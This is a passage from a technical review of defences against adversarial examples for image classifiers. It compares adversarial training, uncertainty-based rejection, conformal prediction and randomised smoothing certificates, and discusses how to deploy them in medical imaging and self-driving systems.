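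None of the three joint training methods beat the simple threshold at 8/255. The learned score came within 1.2 points, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 images. The classify-or-detect method had the same figure in the first two columns, so no image was lost solely because the system rejected a tiny change. This suggests that the method rarely used its option to reject. Confidence-calibrated training lost every image in the middle column, but the tiny changes used there are smaller than one colour step, so saving the image would erase them.

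Joint training did better on MNIST. When rejecting an altered image did not count as an error, an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.4, above the 0.3 used in training, succeeded on 24.5% of images against confidence-calibrated training and on 100% against the simple thresholds. When rejecting an image altered by up to a twentieth of the budget did count as an error, the figure for confidence-calibrated training rose to 99.4%.

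The consistency check in the last row is Chen and colleagues' own method and needs no special training. It uses an adversarially trained model and runs a short PGD attack on each new input to see whether a small change would alter the predicted label. If so, it rejects the input, which in effect means rejecting inputs close to the decision boundary.

An example with a budget of 8 colour steps shows why this can help. Suppose an image lies 6 steps from the boundary and the system rejects everything within 2 steps of it. An attack that uses the full budget can move the image at most 2 steps past the boundary, where the system rejects it instead of accepting it with the wrong label. If the attacker moves the image less than 4 steps, it stays more than 2 steps from the boundary and the system accepts it with the right label. The same idea underlies the converse of Tramèr's theorem, where the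 rejected zone is half the budget wide.

On CIFAR-10, the check used a radius of about 1.4 colour steps and ten PGD steps, which adds about ten forward and backward passes to every prediction. The gain of 7 points over a simple threshold is worthwhile, but it was measured against attacks that the defence's designers built. The check is hard to attack because an attacker cannot easily compute a gradient through its PGD search. Chen and colleagues approximated the gradient, and a better approximation might find more errors.

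### Robust accuracy against rejection quality

The defender's choice of adversarial training method affects the rejection rule even if rejection plays no part in training. A July 2026 benchmark, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with six existing methods: PGD training and TRADES, each with and without adversarial weight perturbation, and two newer methods, IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF. IKL-AT replaces the KL divergence in TRADES with an improved version, and TRADES-EMFF adds evidential outputs from several sets of features.

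The team trained each method with two network sizes and three random seeds. They also used four kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images: a basic version, masking part of the image, learned combinations of edits, and AugMix, which is designed to improve robustness to natural corruptions. The main attack was AutoAttack at 8/255.

The table shows the results for the larger network on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four augmentations. Each figure is also the average of a result on clean images and one under AutoAttack. AUGRC is the share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over coverage levels. The benchmark multiplies it by 100. The last row shows the team's own method.

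| Training method | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 68.05% | 7.85 |
| PGD training with weight perturbation | 68.07% | 8.02 |
| TRADES | 68.53% | 8.49 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 68.56% | 8.51 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.84% | 6.52 |

The other five existing methods all had higher average accuracy than PGD training, but only TRADES with weight perturbation also had a better AUGRC. IKL-AT was almost two points more accurate than PGD training, but its AUGRC was worse (8.00 versus 7.85). A team that chose a model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with a worse system once it added a rejection rule.

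IKL-AT had a better average AUGRC than PGD training under AutoAttack (11.8 against 12.5) but a worse one on clean images (4.2 against 3.2). With basic augmentation, both methods classified about 85% of clean images correctly, but the AUROC for errors was 0.814 for IKL-AT and 0.868 for PGD training. IKL-AT was also worse at separating errors from correct predictions under attack, but its AUGRC there was still better because it made fewer errors.

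This pattern does not hold on CIFAR-100 with the larger network, where IKL-AT had a better AUGRC than PGD training with every augmentation, by about two points on average, and also had higher accuracy. The choice of augmentation affects accuracy too. The average accuracy of TRADES with weight perturbation ranged from 68.5% with AugMix to 71.4% with learned edits, a wider range than separates most of the methods in the table. A defender should therefore compare methods on the actual task, with the augmentation that the final model will use.

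The team also measured the highest coverage that keeps the error rate among accepted predictions at 5% under AutoAttack, using AugMix on CIFAR-10. Coverage was 26% of inputs for TRADES with weight perturbation, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. These models classify about half of the attacked images correctly, so the rejection rule has to discard many correct predictions to remove enough wrong ones.

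### Evidential adversarial training

The team's own method, evidential adversarial training, combines an evidential network with the two-part structure of TRADES. Training works with the logarithms of the network's Dirichlet parameters, η = log α:

min over θ of E [ L_EV(α, y) + β × D(η, η′) ]

η comes from the clean image and η′ from the attacked one. L_EV is the loss on the clean image. One part rewards probability on the correct class, and the other penalises evidence for wrong classes. D uses the same improved KL divergence as IKL-AT to measure how far the attack has moved the outputs. The weight β is 20. The training attack is PGD, but it maximises D rather than the error on the label. The method also uses adversarial weight perturbation.

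Because the values of η are logarithms, limiting how far they move also limits several other quantities. If an attack moves no value of η by more than r, each class's Dirichlet parameter and the total of these parameters change by a factor of at most eʳ, and each class probability changes by a factor of at most e²ʳ. With r = 0.1, a probability of 0.60 can fall no lower than 0.49. This also limits the change in predictive entropy, which the rejection rule uses, so inputs well away from the threshold stay on the same side of it. These limits are useful only if r is small for every change within the budget, which training encourages but does not guarantee.

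The method serves the first aim, keeping predictions right and confident. The term D pulls the output for an attacked image back towards the output for the clean image. It raises entropy only indirectly, if at all, although the team describes the method as pushing adversarial inputs towards higher entropy.

On CIFAR-10, the method reached 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES with weight perturbation, which had the best existing trade-off. Each training epoch took about two thirds as long as with TRADES with weight perturbation. The method also beat IKL-AT on Tiny ImageNet, with an AUGRC of 24.3 against 25.9 under one of the augmentations.

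The gains are smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, average AUGRC was 17.4 for evidential training and 17.6 for IKL-AT. Under AutoAttack alone, IKL-AT did slightly better, at 24.7 against 25.3. For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, plain PGD training had the lower AUGRC under two of the four augmentations.

The team also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These results are for CIFAR-10 with AugMix:

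| Version | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy as the clean loss | 69.56% | 7.88 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.46% | 8.21 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 20.11% | 37.67 |
| D compares α instead of log α | 67.32% | 10.26 |
| D compares class probabilities | 64.64% | 10.43 |
| Training attack maximises cross-entropy | 71.26% | 6.38 |

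The evidential loss, the weight perturbation and the use of logarithms all contribute to the result. The version without the alignment term is less informative than it looks, because it classified only 39% of clean images correctly. That is far below any ordinary network, so its training had failed for reasons beyond a lack of robustness.

The team presents the attack on the evidence as a way to test the uncertainty estimate during training, but the last row shows, surprisingly, that the ordinary attack gave a better AUGRC and nearly the same accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to come from the loss terms rather than from training against an uncertainty attack. Similarly, Obadinma and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training protected calibration better than training on calibration attacks did.

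### The missing attack on the rejection rule

The benchmark and its supplement use AutoAttack and PGD with 20 and 100 steps. These attacks are all designed to change the predicted label. None is designed to produce wrong predictions with low entropy, or to raise the entropy of correct predictions so that they are rejected. The reported AUGRC and coverage are therefore optimistic for every method, including the new one.

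Existing results show that the choice of attack matters, because an attack that causes more errors can do less damage to the rejection rule. For evidential training with the smaller network and AugMix on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.943 under AutoAttack and 0.771 under 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy was higher under PGD, at 54.9% compared with 49.8%, but AUGRC was worse, at 15.9 compared with 14.0.

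A likely reason is that AutoAttack's standard software returns the original image whenever all its attacks fail. The correct predictions in the test then come from clean images, on which the model is confident, and the wrong ones come from attacked images, which makes the two unusually easy to separate. PGD, by contrast, alters even the images that the model still gets right, which lowers its confidence in them.

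Much of evidential training's advantage under attack disappears with PGD. The team attacked the larger network with 100 PGD steps and used predictive entropy as the rejection score for every method. With the augmentation that masks part of the image, AUGRC on attacked images was 13.1 for evidential training and 13.4 for TRADES with weight perturbation. With AugMix, the figures were 13.2 and 13.3, and the TRADES result varied by 1.9 between seeds. Evidential training kept a clear lead on clean images, so it may still be the better choice where attacks are rare.

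An attack on the rejection rule itself could change the ranking of the methods again, as Chen and colleagues' attacks did for confidence-calibrated training. A defender considering evidential training should therefore test it against attacks that raise its uncertainty estimate and attacks that lower it. The defender should run the same tests on TRADES with weight perturbation, with both methods' thresholds set to reject the same share of clean images.

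## Obtaining guarantees under attack

A rejection rule that survives many attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Some methods avoid this problem by proving a limit on what any attacker within a stated budget can achieve. Most build on conformal prediction or on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input.

### Conformal prediction without an attacker

Conformal prediction outputs sets that contain the correct label at a rate the user chooses. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction, which works with any trained classifier:

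1. Collect n labelled inputs that played no part in training. These are the calibration inputs.
2. For each one, compute a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability of the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the acceptable share of sets that miss the correct label.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and include each label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

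With 19 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 18th smallest calibration score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is at or below the cut-off in 18 of those places, so the prediction set contains the correct label 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger.

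Suppose the cut-off is 0.75 and the model outputs 0.60 for cat, 0.22 for dog and 0.18 for fox. The scores are 0.40, 0.78 and 0.82, so the set contains only "cat". A natural rejection rule accepts a prediction whenever the set has exactly one label. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so it may not hold for the accepted ones. If half of the sets have one label and all the misses fall among them, one accepted prediction in five is wrong.

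The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 calibration inputs, the actual rate typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points, compared with about one point for 999 inputs.

### Why an attack breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. An attacker alters only the new input, to raise the score of the correct label. In the example, an attack might change the outputs to 0.20 for cat, 0.62 for dog and 0.18 for fox. The score for "cat" is now 0.80, above the cut-off, so the set contains only "dog" and the system accepts a wrong answer.

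In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), the share of prediction sets containing the correct label fell drastically even when the change to the image was imperceptible. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) attributes the same failure in network security to a mismatch between the calibration data and the attacked data.

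### Calibrating on attacked images

A defender can restore exchangeability by attacking the calibration images too. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, with a coverage target of 90%. For networks without adversarial training, the prediction sets contained the correct label often enough to meet it, but only because they contained nearly all 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, the same networks' sets averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100.

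Adversarial training made the sets useful again. The table shows the average number of labels per set under AutoAttack at 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The last two rows show changes that Liu and colleagues made to PGD training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Caltech-256 (257) | CUB-200, birds (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
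| PGD training | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| TRADES | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| MART | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |
| PGD training with entropy penalty | 2.45 | 13.29 | 21.19 | 16.47 |
| PGD training with rank weighting | 2.50 | 11.61 | 18.54 | 16.56 |

MART had higher robust accuracy than PGD training on all four datasets, but also larger prediction sets. Robust accuracy measures only how often the model ranks the correct label first, while set size also depends on how low the model ranks that label when it isn't first. TRADES produced larger sets than PGD training on all four datasets under a 100-step PGD attack, but only on the bird images under AutoAttack.

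The entropy penalty trains the model to spread its probability over fewer classes. Rank weighting gives more weight to training images whose correct label ranks near the top but not first. These changes reduce set size, but with rank weighting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD fell from 50.2% to 47.5%. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that maximises entropy, and the entropy penalty still reduced the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 23.8 labels to 21.8.

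The AutoAttack figures probably understate the size of the prediction sets. For PGD training on CIFAR-100, the average set contained 23.79 labels under 100 steps of PGD but only 14.29 under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack caused more errors. As with evidential training, the likely reason is that AutoAttack leaves an image unaltered when it fails to make the model misclassify it, so that image keeps its small set.

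A more serious limitation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the defender has to know the attack in advance. The guarantee covers only attacks of the kind used for calibration, and a real attacker can choose a different kind.

### Raising the cut-off to cover every allowed attack

Robust conformal prediction requires a bound on how far any allowed change can move a score, rather than knowledge of the attack. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which applies the idea to control systems, gives the basic rule of adding this bound to the cut-off. If no attack within the budget can move a score by more than 0.1, the cut-off rises from 0.75 to 0.85. A correct label that scored at most 0.75 before the attack scores at most 0.85 after it, so at least 90% of the sets still contain the correct label.

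But the sets grow even when nobody attacks. In the cat example, the scores of 0.40, 0.78 and 0.82 are all below the new cut-off, so the set contains all three labels. A rule that accepts only one-label sets would now reject this correct prediction.

The bound on how much an attack can change a label's score has to be tight, or the prediction set will include every label. Massena and colleagues use Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. They turn each class output f into a score of 1 − sigmoid((f − b)/T), where b and T are constants. If the output never changes by more than the input does, an attack with a Euclidean budget of ε can change this score by at most ε/(4T). With ε = 0.02 and T = 0.05, the bound is 0.1.

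On ImageNet with a budget of 0.02, their sets contained an average of 111 of the 1,000 labels. A rival method based on random noise returned all 1,000 labels, but it used only about 1,000 noisy copies of each image, fewer than the roughly 10,000 it normally needs. The budget is also tiny, equivalent to changing a single colour value by five steps.

Massena and colleagues also offer an alternative for defenders who want to keep the ordinary small sets. It uses extra labelled data to calculate the minimum rate at which those sets will still contain the correct label under attack, for all attack budgets at once. They found that earlier calculations of this kind contained a mistake similar to overfitting, which the extra data avoids.

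The intrusion-detection study instead looks for a representation of the traffic that the attacker's permitted changes cannot affect. Those changes then don't alter the scores, so the cut-off can stay the same, but the model loses any useful information in the features that the attacker controls.

### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Randomised smoothing gives a bound for any classifier, whatever its design. In the method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. Suppose that class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then no change with a Euclidean size below the certified radius R can alter the answer:

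R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these numbers are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. Moving the input by a distance r can lower a class's probability from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 can lower a probability of 0.90 only to 0.75. A move of 0.64 can lower it to 0.50, where the second most likely class may be equally probable.

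A radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image covers changes of up to 2.9 steps to every colour value, but not the usual maximum of 8.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the system uses a lower confidence limit estimated from the copies. If all 1,000 copies agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.993, and the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.23. Reaching a radius of 1.91 takes 100,000 copies in full agreement, so large radii need a lot of computation.

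Smoothing has built-in rejection. It returns no answer when the top class does not lead clearly, which keeps the chance of misidentifying the smoothed model's top class below a chosen level. That class may still be incorrect, even when its lead is clear. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving failed certifications out of the results would overstate the guarantee. Failed certifications can also be common. Adding more noise lowers accuracy on clean images, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) found that missing answers may contribute more to this loss than wrong ones.

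Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) measured it for a CIFAR-10 model that combines smoothing with adversarial training. It was 76.9% with no attack, 60.2% at a budget of 0.4 and 49.1% at 0.6. The adversarially trained models in Bunzel's collection averaged 76.4% at 0.5, but that figure comes from known attacks, and new ones could lower it. Part of the gap arises because the proof has to hold for every possible classifier with the same probabilities.

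### Robust sets from one noisy copy

Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2025 method, RCP1, applies the smoothing bound to conformal prediction as a whole instead of to each score. The defender adds noise once to every calibration input, and the system adds it once to every new input. Calibration then uses a higher target, so that the worst attack can lower the rate only to the one the user wants:

raised target = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + r/σ)

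With σ = 0.5 and a budget of r = 0.25, the raised target is 96.3%. These are the results for σ = 0.5 and a final guarantee of 90%:

| Euclidean budget | Labels per set, CIFAR-10 (of 10) | Labels per set, ImageNet (of 1,000) | ImageNet sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 14 | 13.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 34 | 8.2% |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 98 | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 10.0 | 275 | 1.2% |

At a budget of 1.0, every ImageNet set contained all 1,000 labels. The jump to ten labels on CIFAR-10 is partly due to the small calibration set. At a budget of 0.75, the raised target is 99.7%, but about 205 calibration images can support at most 99.5%, so the method has to include every label. More calibration images should make these sets smaller.

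The last column matters most for a rejection rule. A system that accepted only one-label sets would answer 8.2% of ImageNet inputs at a budget of 0.25. The larger sets may still help a reviewer by narrowing down the possible answers.

With a large model, RCP1 processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while a method that needs 128 noisy copies of each image to produce prediction sets of similar size took almost six hours. The system has to draw new noise for every input, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee.

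### Certified rejection

Däubener and colleagues build a rejection rule into smoothing by treating "uncertain" as one more class. If the uncertainty estimate for a noisy copy exceeds the threshold, that copy counts as a vote for "uncertain". The system rejects the input if "uncertain" wins. This gives two certified distances:

- Within R_CC, the answer stays the same and the system still accepts it. The formula is the usual one, but "uncertain" can be the runner-up.
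- Within R_NCL, the system either gives the same answer or rejects. Here p_A also includes the votes for "uncertain", and the runner-up is another real class.

The table continues the example with σ = 0.5.

| Votes for cat / uncertain / dog | R_CC | R_NCL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / no rejection / 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 0.89 / 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the rule takes votes equally from the right and the wrong class. An attacker needs a larger change to get "dog" accepted, but a smaller one to cause a rejection. In the third row, the rule takes votes mostly from the wrong class, and both attacks need a larger change. R_CC also covers uncertainty attacks that aim to cause rejections.

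In tests, the largest average gain in R_NCL was 20.93%, for a CIFAR-10 model trained with Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated method. The uncertainty measure was the gap between the two highest probabilities. R_CC fell by 11.75% for the same model. On ImageNet, using the probability gap raised R_NCL by 7–13% and lowered R_CC by 1–5%.

These gains affect few images at any given budget. With entropy as the uncertainty measure, the share of CIFAR-10 images that were classified correctly and certified against a wrong accepted answer at 0.4 rose from 60.2% to 60.9% for the adversarially trained model and from 45.4% to 46.7% for the confidence-calibrated one. Most of the tests needed 100,000 noisy copies per image.

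*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses distances between features. It proves that, with a chosen probability, the classifier rejects an adversarial example unless the attacker's change exceeds a certain size. The proof covers only altered copies of training inputs, but real attackers can also alter new inputs.

### A cheaper rule with an average guarantee

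Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, calibrate an ordinary confidence threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. Their method, ProxC, works like this:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred clean images, which need no labels.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the model's confidence.
3. Find the lowest confidence threshold at which very few of the uncertified images pass.
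4. In use, add noise once to each input and accept the prediction if the confidence exceeds the threshold.

With the standard setting, the system accepts a prediction changed by an attack on at most 5% of all inputs, on average. To allow for the attack, step 3 uses a stricter limit. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% for a Euclidean budget of 0.14 and 0.4% for a budget of 0.5. The results below are for ImageNet with a budget of 0.14.

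| Rule | Accepted | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| ProxC, then the full certificate if ProxC rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

ProxC needs only one run for its decision, but finding the label takes another 50 runs. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%, well below the limit. ProxC accepted 29.0% of images at a budget of 0.5, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate. ProxC also works on text. For a news classifier and an attacker who may insert three words or word fragments, it accepted 23.9% of articles, compared with 61.8% for the full certificate.

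The guarantee concerns changed predictions, and a prediction can be wrong without any attack. At 0.14, ProxC accepted 56.1% of the images, but only 48.5% of the images were both accepted and correctly classified, so about one accepted prediction in seven was wrong. For the full certificate, it was one in five. A defender who needs a low selective risk has to measure it separately and may need a stricter threshold.

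### When a guarantee is worth its cost

A smoothing certificate covers changes to a single input up to a set distance, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Conformal sets and ProxC guarantee only an average over inputs from the same source as the calibration data. Individual classes can do much worse than that average, and an attacker who can choose inputs can concentrate on those classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot choose which inputs to alter. That may be reasonable when someone tampers with ordinary traffic on its way to the system, but a malware author decides which file to send, so a certificate for each input is safer against malware.

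These guarantees hold only within their stated budgets, which are small. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean budget of 0.14 allows a change of less than a tenth of a colour step in every value, while the standard ImageNet test allows four steps. A sticker on a road sign is far outside any of the radii above, so models with these guarantees still need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

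For large numbers of inputs, the cost of reviews can matter more than the cost of computing. At the acceptance rates in the table, a service that receives 100,000 images a day would reject about 14,000 more of them with ProxC alone than with the full certificate. Reviewing those images at £10 each would cost about £140,000 a day. The full certificate would need 195 million more model runs, which would probably cost much less for a small network. Using ProxC first and the full certificate only when needed would save more than half of those runs without adding reviews. ProxC alone makes more sense when the system has to answer quickly or the model is very expensive to run.

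Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC where a limited error rate is tolerable, for example in checking large datasets, filtering content or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. Where a single accepted error could be disastrous, a 5% average error rate is too weak a guarantee. The full certificate is worth using there if small changes are a realistic threat and the system has a safe fallback for the many inputs it will reject.

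## Choosing and running the defences in a safety-critical system

Benchmarks rank defences by their scores, but the right choice for a deployed system also depends on what happens after a rejection. Four questions decide most cases:

1. Is there a plausible attacker? Someone must be able to alter the inputs and must gain from a wrong answer or a stoppage. A clinic that bills an insurer for the scans it submits meets both conditions. A camera on a closed production line probably meets neither.
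2. Is there a safe fallback, such as a person, a simpler model or a safe stop?
3. How fast must the system act? A fallback that takes longer than the system can wait doesn't count.
4. How many rejections can people review? If a team can review 150 of 10,000 inputs a day, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 1.5%, and well below it if the team is to have time for real attacks.

| Plausible attacker | Fallback that works in time | Reasonable choice |
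|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither defence; work on accuracy and natural shifts |
| No | Yes | Rejection rule alone |
| Yes | No | Adversarial training alone, if the model should be deciding at all |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Without an attacker, adversarial training mostly lowers accuracy, but a rejection rule is still useful because models also make mistakes on blurred or unfamiliar inputs. One exception to the last row is a system where attacks are very rare and ordinary errors are serious. The rejection rule alone may do less harm overall in that case. The number of reviewers mainly affects the threshold. Chow's rule sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong prediction against that of a rejection, but a small team may have to accept more predictions than that threshold allows.

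### A scan that can wait and a vehicle that can't

When a hospital's model rejects a scan, a radiologist reads it, as would have happened without the model. This takes a few minutes and may cause a delay, so the hospital can let the model reject scans quite freely. Attacks are also plausible. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) mentions healthcare fraud and false referrals as motives, and notes that an attacker can compute changes to an image that fool the model without having any of the medical images used in training. A hospital is therefore a good place to use both defences.

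A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in the two seconds its driver takes to react. Stopping the car isn't always safe, because braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash.

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, measured how a simple fallback affects a self-driving car's safety and progress. They used a planner that scores thousands of possible paths and picks the best one. When its uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the system switched to the closest of 20 preset paths. With their own uncertainty measure, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7 out of 100, but the score for progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2. The car was safer mainly because it made so little progress. Three other uncertainty measures gave similar results. A better fallback or a less sensitive threshold would presumably reduce progress less.

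Sima and colleagues prefer to adjust the planner while it drives, with a small training step that lowers its uncertainty. This gave the best overall score, 92.6, compared with 90.3 for the unmodified planner. But the tests did not include attacks. An attack that makes the planner confidently wrong would leave little uncertainty to reduce, and training on altered camera images might make its errors worse.

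Monitors that hand control back to the driver have a similar problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that several of them often disengaged the driving function. Its own monitor, which uses readable rules, reduced hazards about as well with far less interruption.

A vehicle has to rely more heavily on adversarial training, because it corrects the model's answer without a delay. Uncertainty estimates are still useful if the car responds to them gradually. It can slow down, leave a larger gap or give more weight to another sensor, and stop completely only if those measures aren't enough.

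### One day's operation

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, an attacker has altered 100 of them, and the rejection rule wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. The 9,900 clean inputs produce 99 false alarms a day.

| Situation | Alarms | Real attacks among them | Attacked inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker unaware of the rule, 90% detected | 189 | 90 (48%) | 10 |
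| Informed attacker, 10% detected | 109 | 10 (9%) | 90 |

The informed attacker causes fewer alarms than the unaware one. The number of false alarms varies by chance by about ten from day to day, so a total of 109 looks normal even though 90 attacked inputs went undetected. An operator who sees alarms fall from 189 to 109 might conclude that the attacks are ending.

Adversarial training limits the errors in the last row of the table. Suppose an undefended model gets every attacked input wrong, while a robust one gets 75% right, as the best models do on CIFAR-10. Then, even if the rejection rule fails completely, at most 25 of the 100 attacked inputs can lead to wrong answers, compared with 90 in the table.

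Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. If the robust model loses 5.9 percentage points on them, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison at the start, it makes about 584 more errors among the 9,900 clean inputs. The rejection rule would catch some of these, but if we ignore that, an error caused by an attack has to do about nine times as much harm as an ordinary one for adversarial training to reduce total harm. A mislabelled holiday photo wouldn't do that much harm, but a missed weapon in a baggage scan easily could.

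### Why the failure rates do not multiply

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, point out that redundancy lowers failure rates only if the failures are independent. When a robust model is combined with a rejection rule, the prediction and the uncertainty estimate usually come from the same network and the same image, so one change to the image affects both. So if the model gets 25% of attacked inputs wrong and the rule misses 10% of wrong predictions, one cannot simply multiply the two rates and expect 2.5% of attacks to succeed.

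The multiplication would fail even if the rule's decision on each altered image were pure chance, because the attacker can try again. Suppose an attacker can get 250 of 1,000 images misclassified, each in many different ways, and each altered version has a 10% chance of passing the rule. With one version per image, about 25 wrong answers get through. With ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and about 163 get through. With 22 versions, about 225 do. An attacker with a copy of the system can test versions in private and submit only those that work, and can find them much more efficiently by following the gradient than by guessing.

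Knowing how the defence worked, Carlini and Wagner attacked dropout uncertainty by searching for confident adversarial examples, and they nearly always succeeded. Däubener and colleagues explain that a confidence-based rule can withstand such a search only if confidence is low all around ordinary inputs, so that no confident adversarial example exists.

A rejection rule can't add wrong answers, so in the example at most 250 can get through. The robust model sets this limit. A defender should plan for 250 wrong answers until an adaptive attack on the whole system supports a lower figure.

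The second check is more useful when it relies on something the attacker doesn't control. A radar reading can contradict a camera image, and a patient's earlier scans can contradict today's. Fooling two sources at once is harder, though a determined attacker may still manage it.

### Both defences in medical imaging

Joel and colleagues compared detection, adversarial training and the two combined in cancer imaging. They trained classifiers to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. Changing each pixel by at most 0.004, about one grey step, reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.7% on MRI. The detector was a separate network trained to recognise altered images, rather than an uncertainty estimate. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked.

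| Defence | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The combination was best only on CT. But the scores are hard to compare directly, because attacked images that the detector removes are excluded from the score, while clean images that it wrongly removes count as errors. Adversarial training has to get the attacked images right to reach the same score.

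In a closely related test, the detector made no mistakes on CT and mammograms. If it did as well here, it removed every attacked image, and the last row shows the robust model's accuracy on clean images. Combining the defences would then not explain the improvement on CT, and the lower figure for mammograms would be the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. On MRI the detector was right only about 90% of the time, and it probably removed clean scans that the robust model would have classified correctly.

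The attacker in this study knew the classifier but ignored the detector, which had been trained on the same kind of attack. Carlini and Wagner evaded separate detector networks quite easily, so an informed attacker could make the results in the "Detection" row much worse. The "Adversarial training" row doesn't depend on the detector, so it is more trustworthy for a hospital that worries about informed attackers, even where its numbers are lower.

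The loss of accuracy on clean scans may be avoidable, although *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes it as usual. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found no significant loss on X-rays when the training set was large and the network used separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. The robust models also worked well on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. If a hospital can also avoid the loss on its own scans, most of the 584 extra errors in the daily example disappear, and adversarial training becomes worthwhile even when attacks are rare.

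A defence that works on one type of medical image may not work on another. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* studied a single pattern that fools a model on most images, so an attacker doesn't have to compute a new change for each one. Five rounds of adversarial retraining reduced the pattern's success rate from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans and from 81.7% to 46.7% on chest X-rays, but hardly at all on skin lesions. Even on retinal scans, the retrained model still misread about 40% of the healthy ones.

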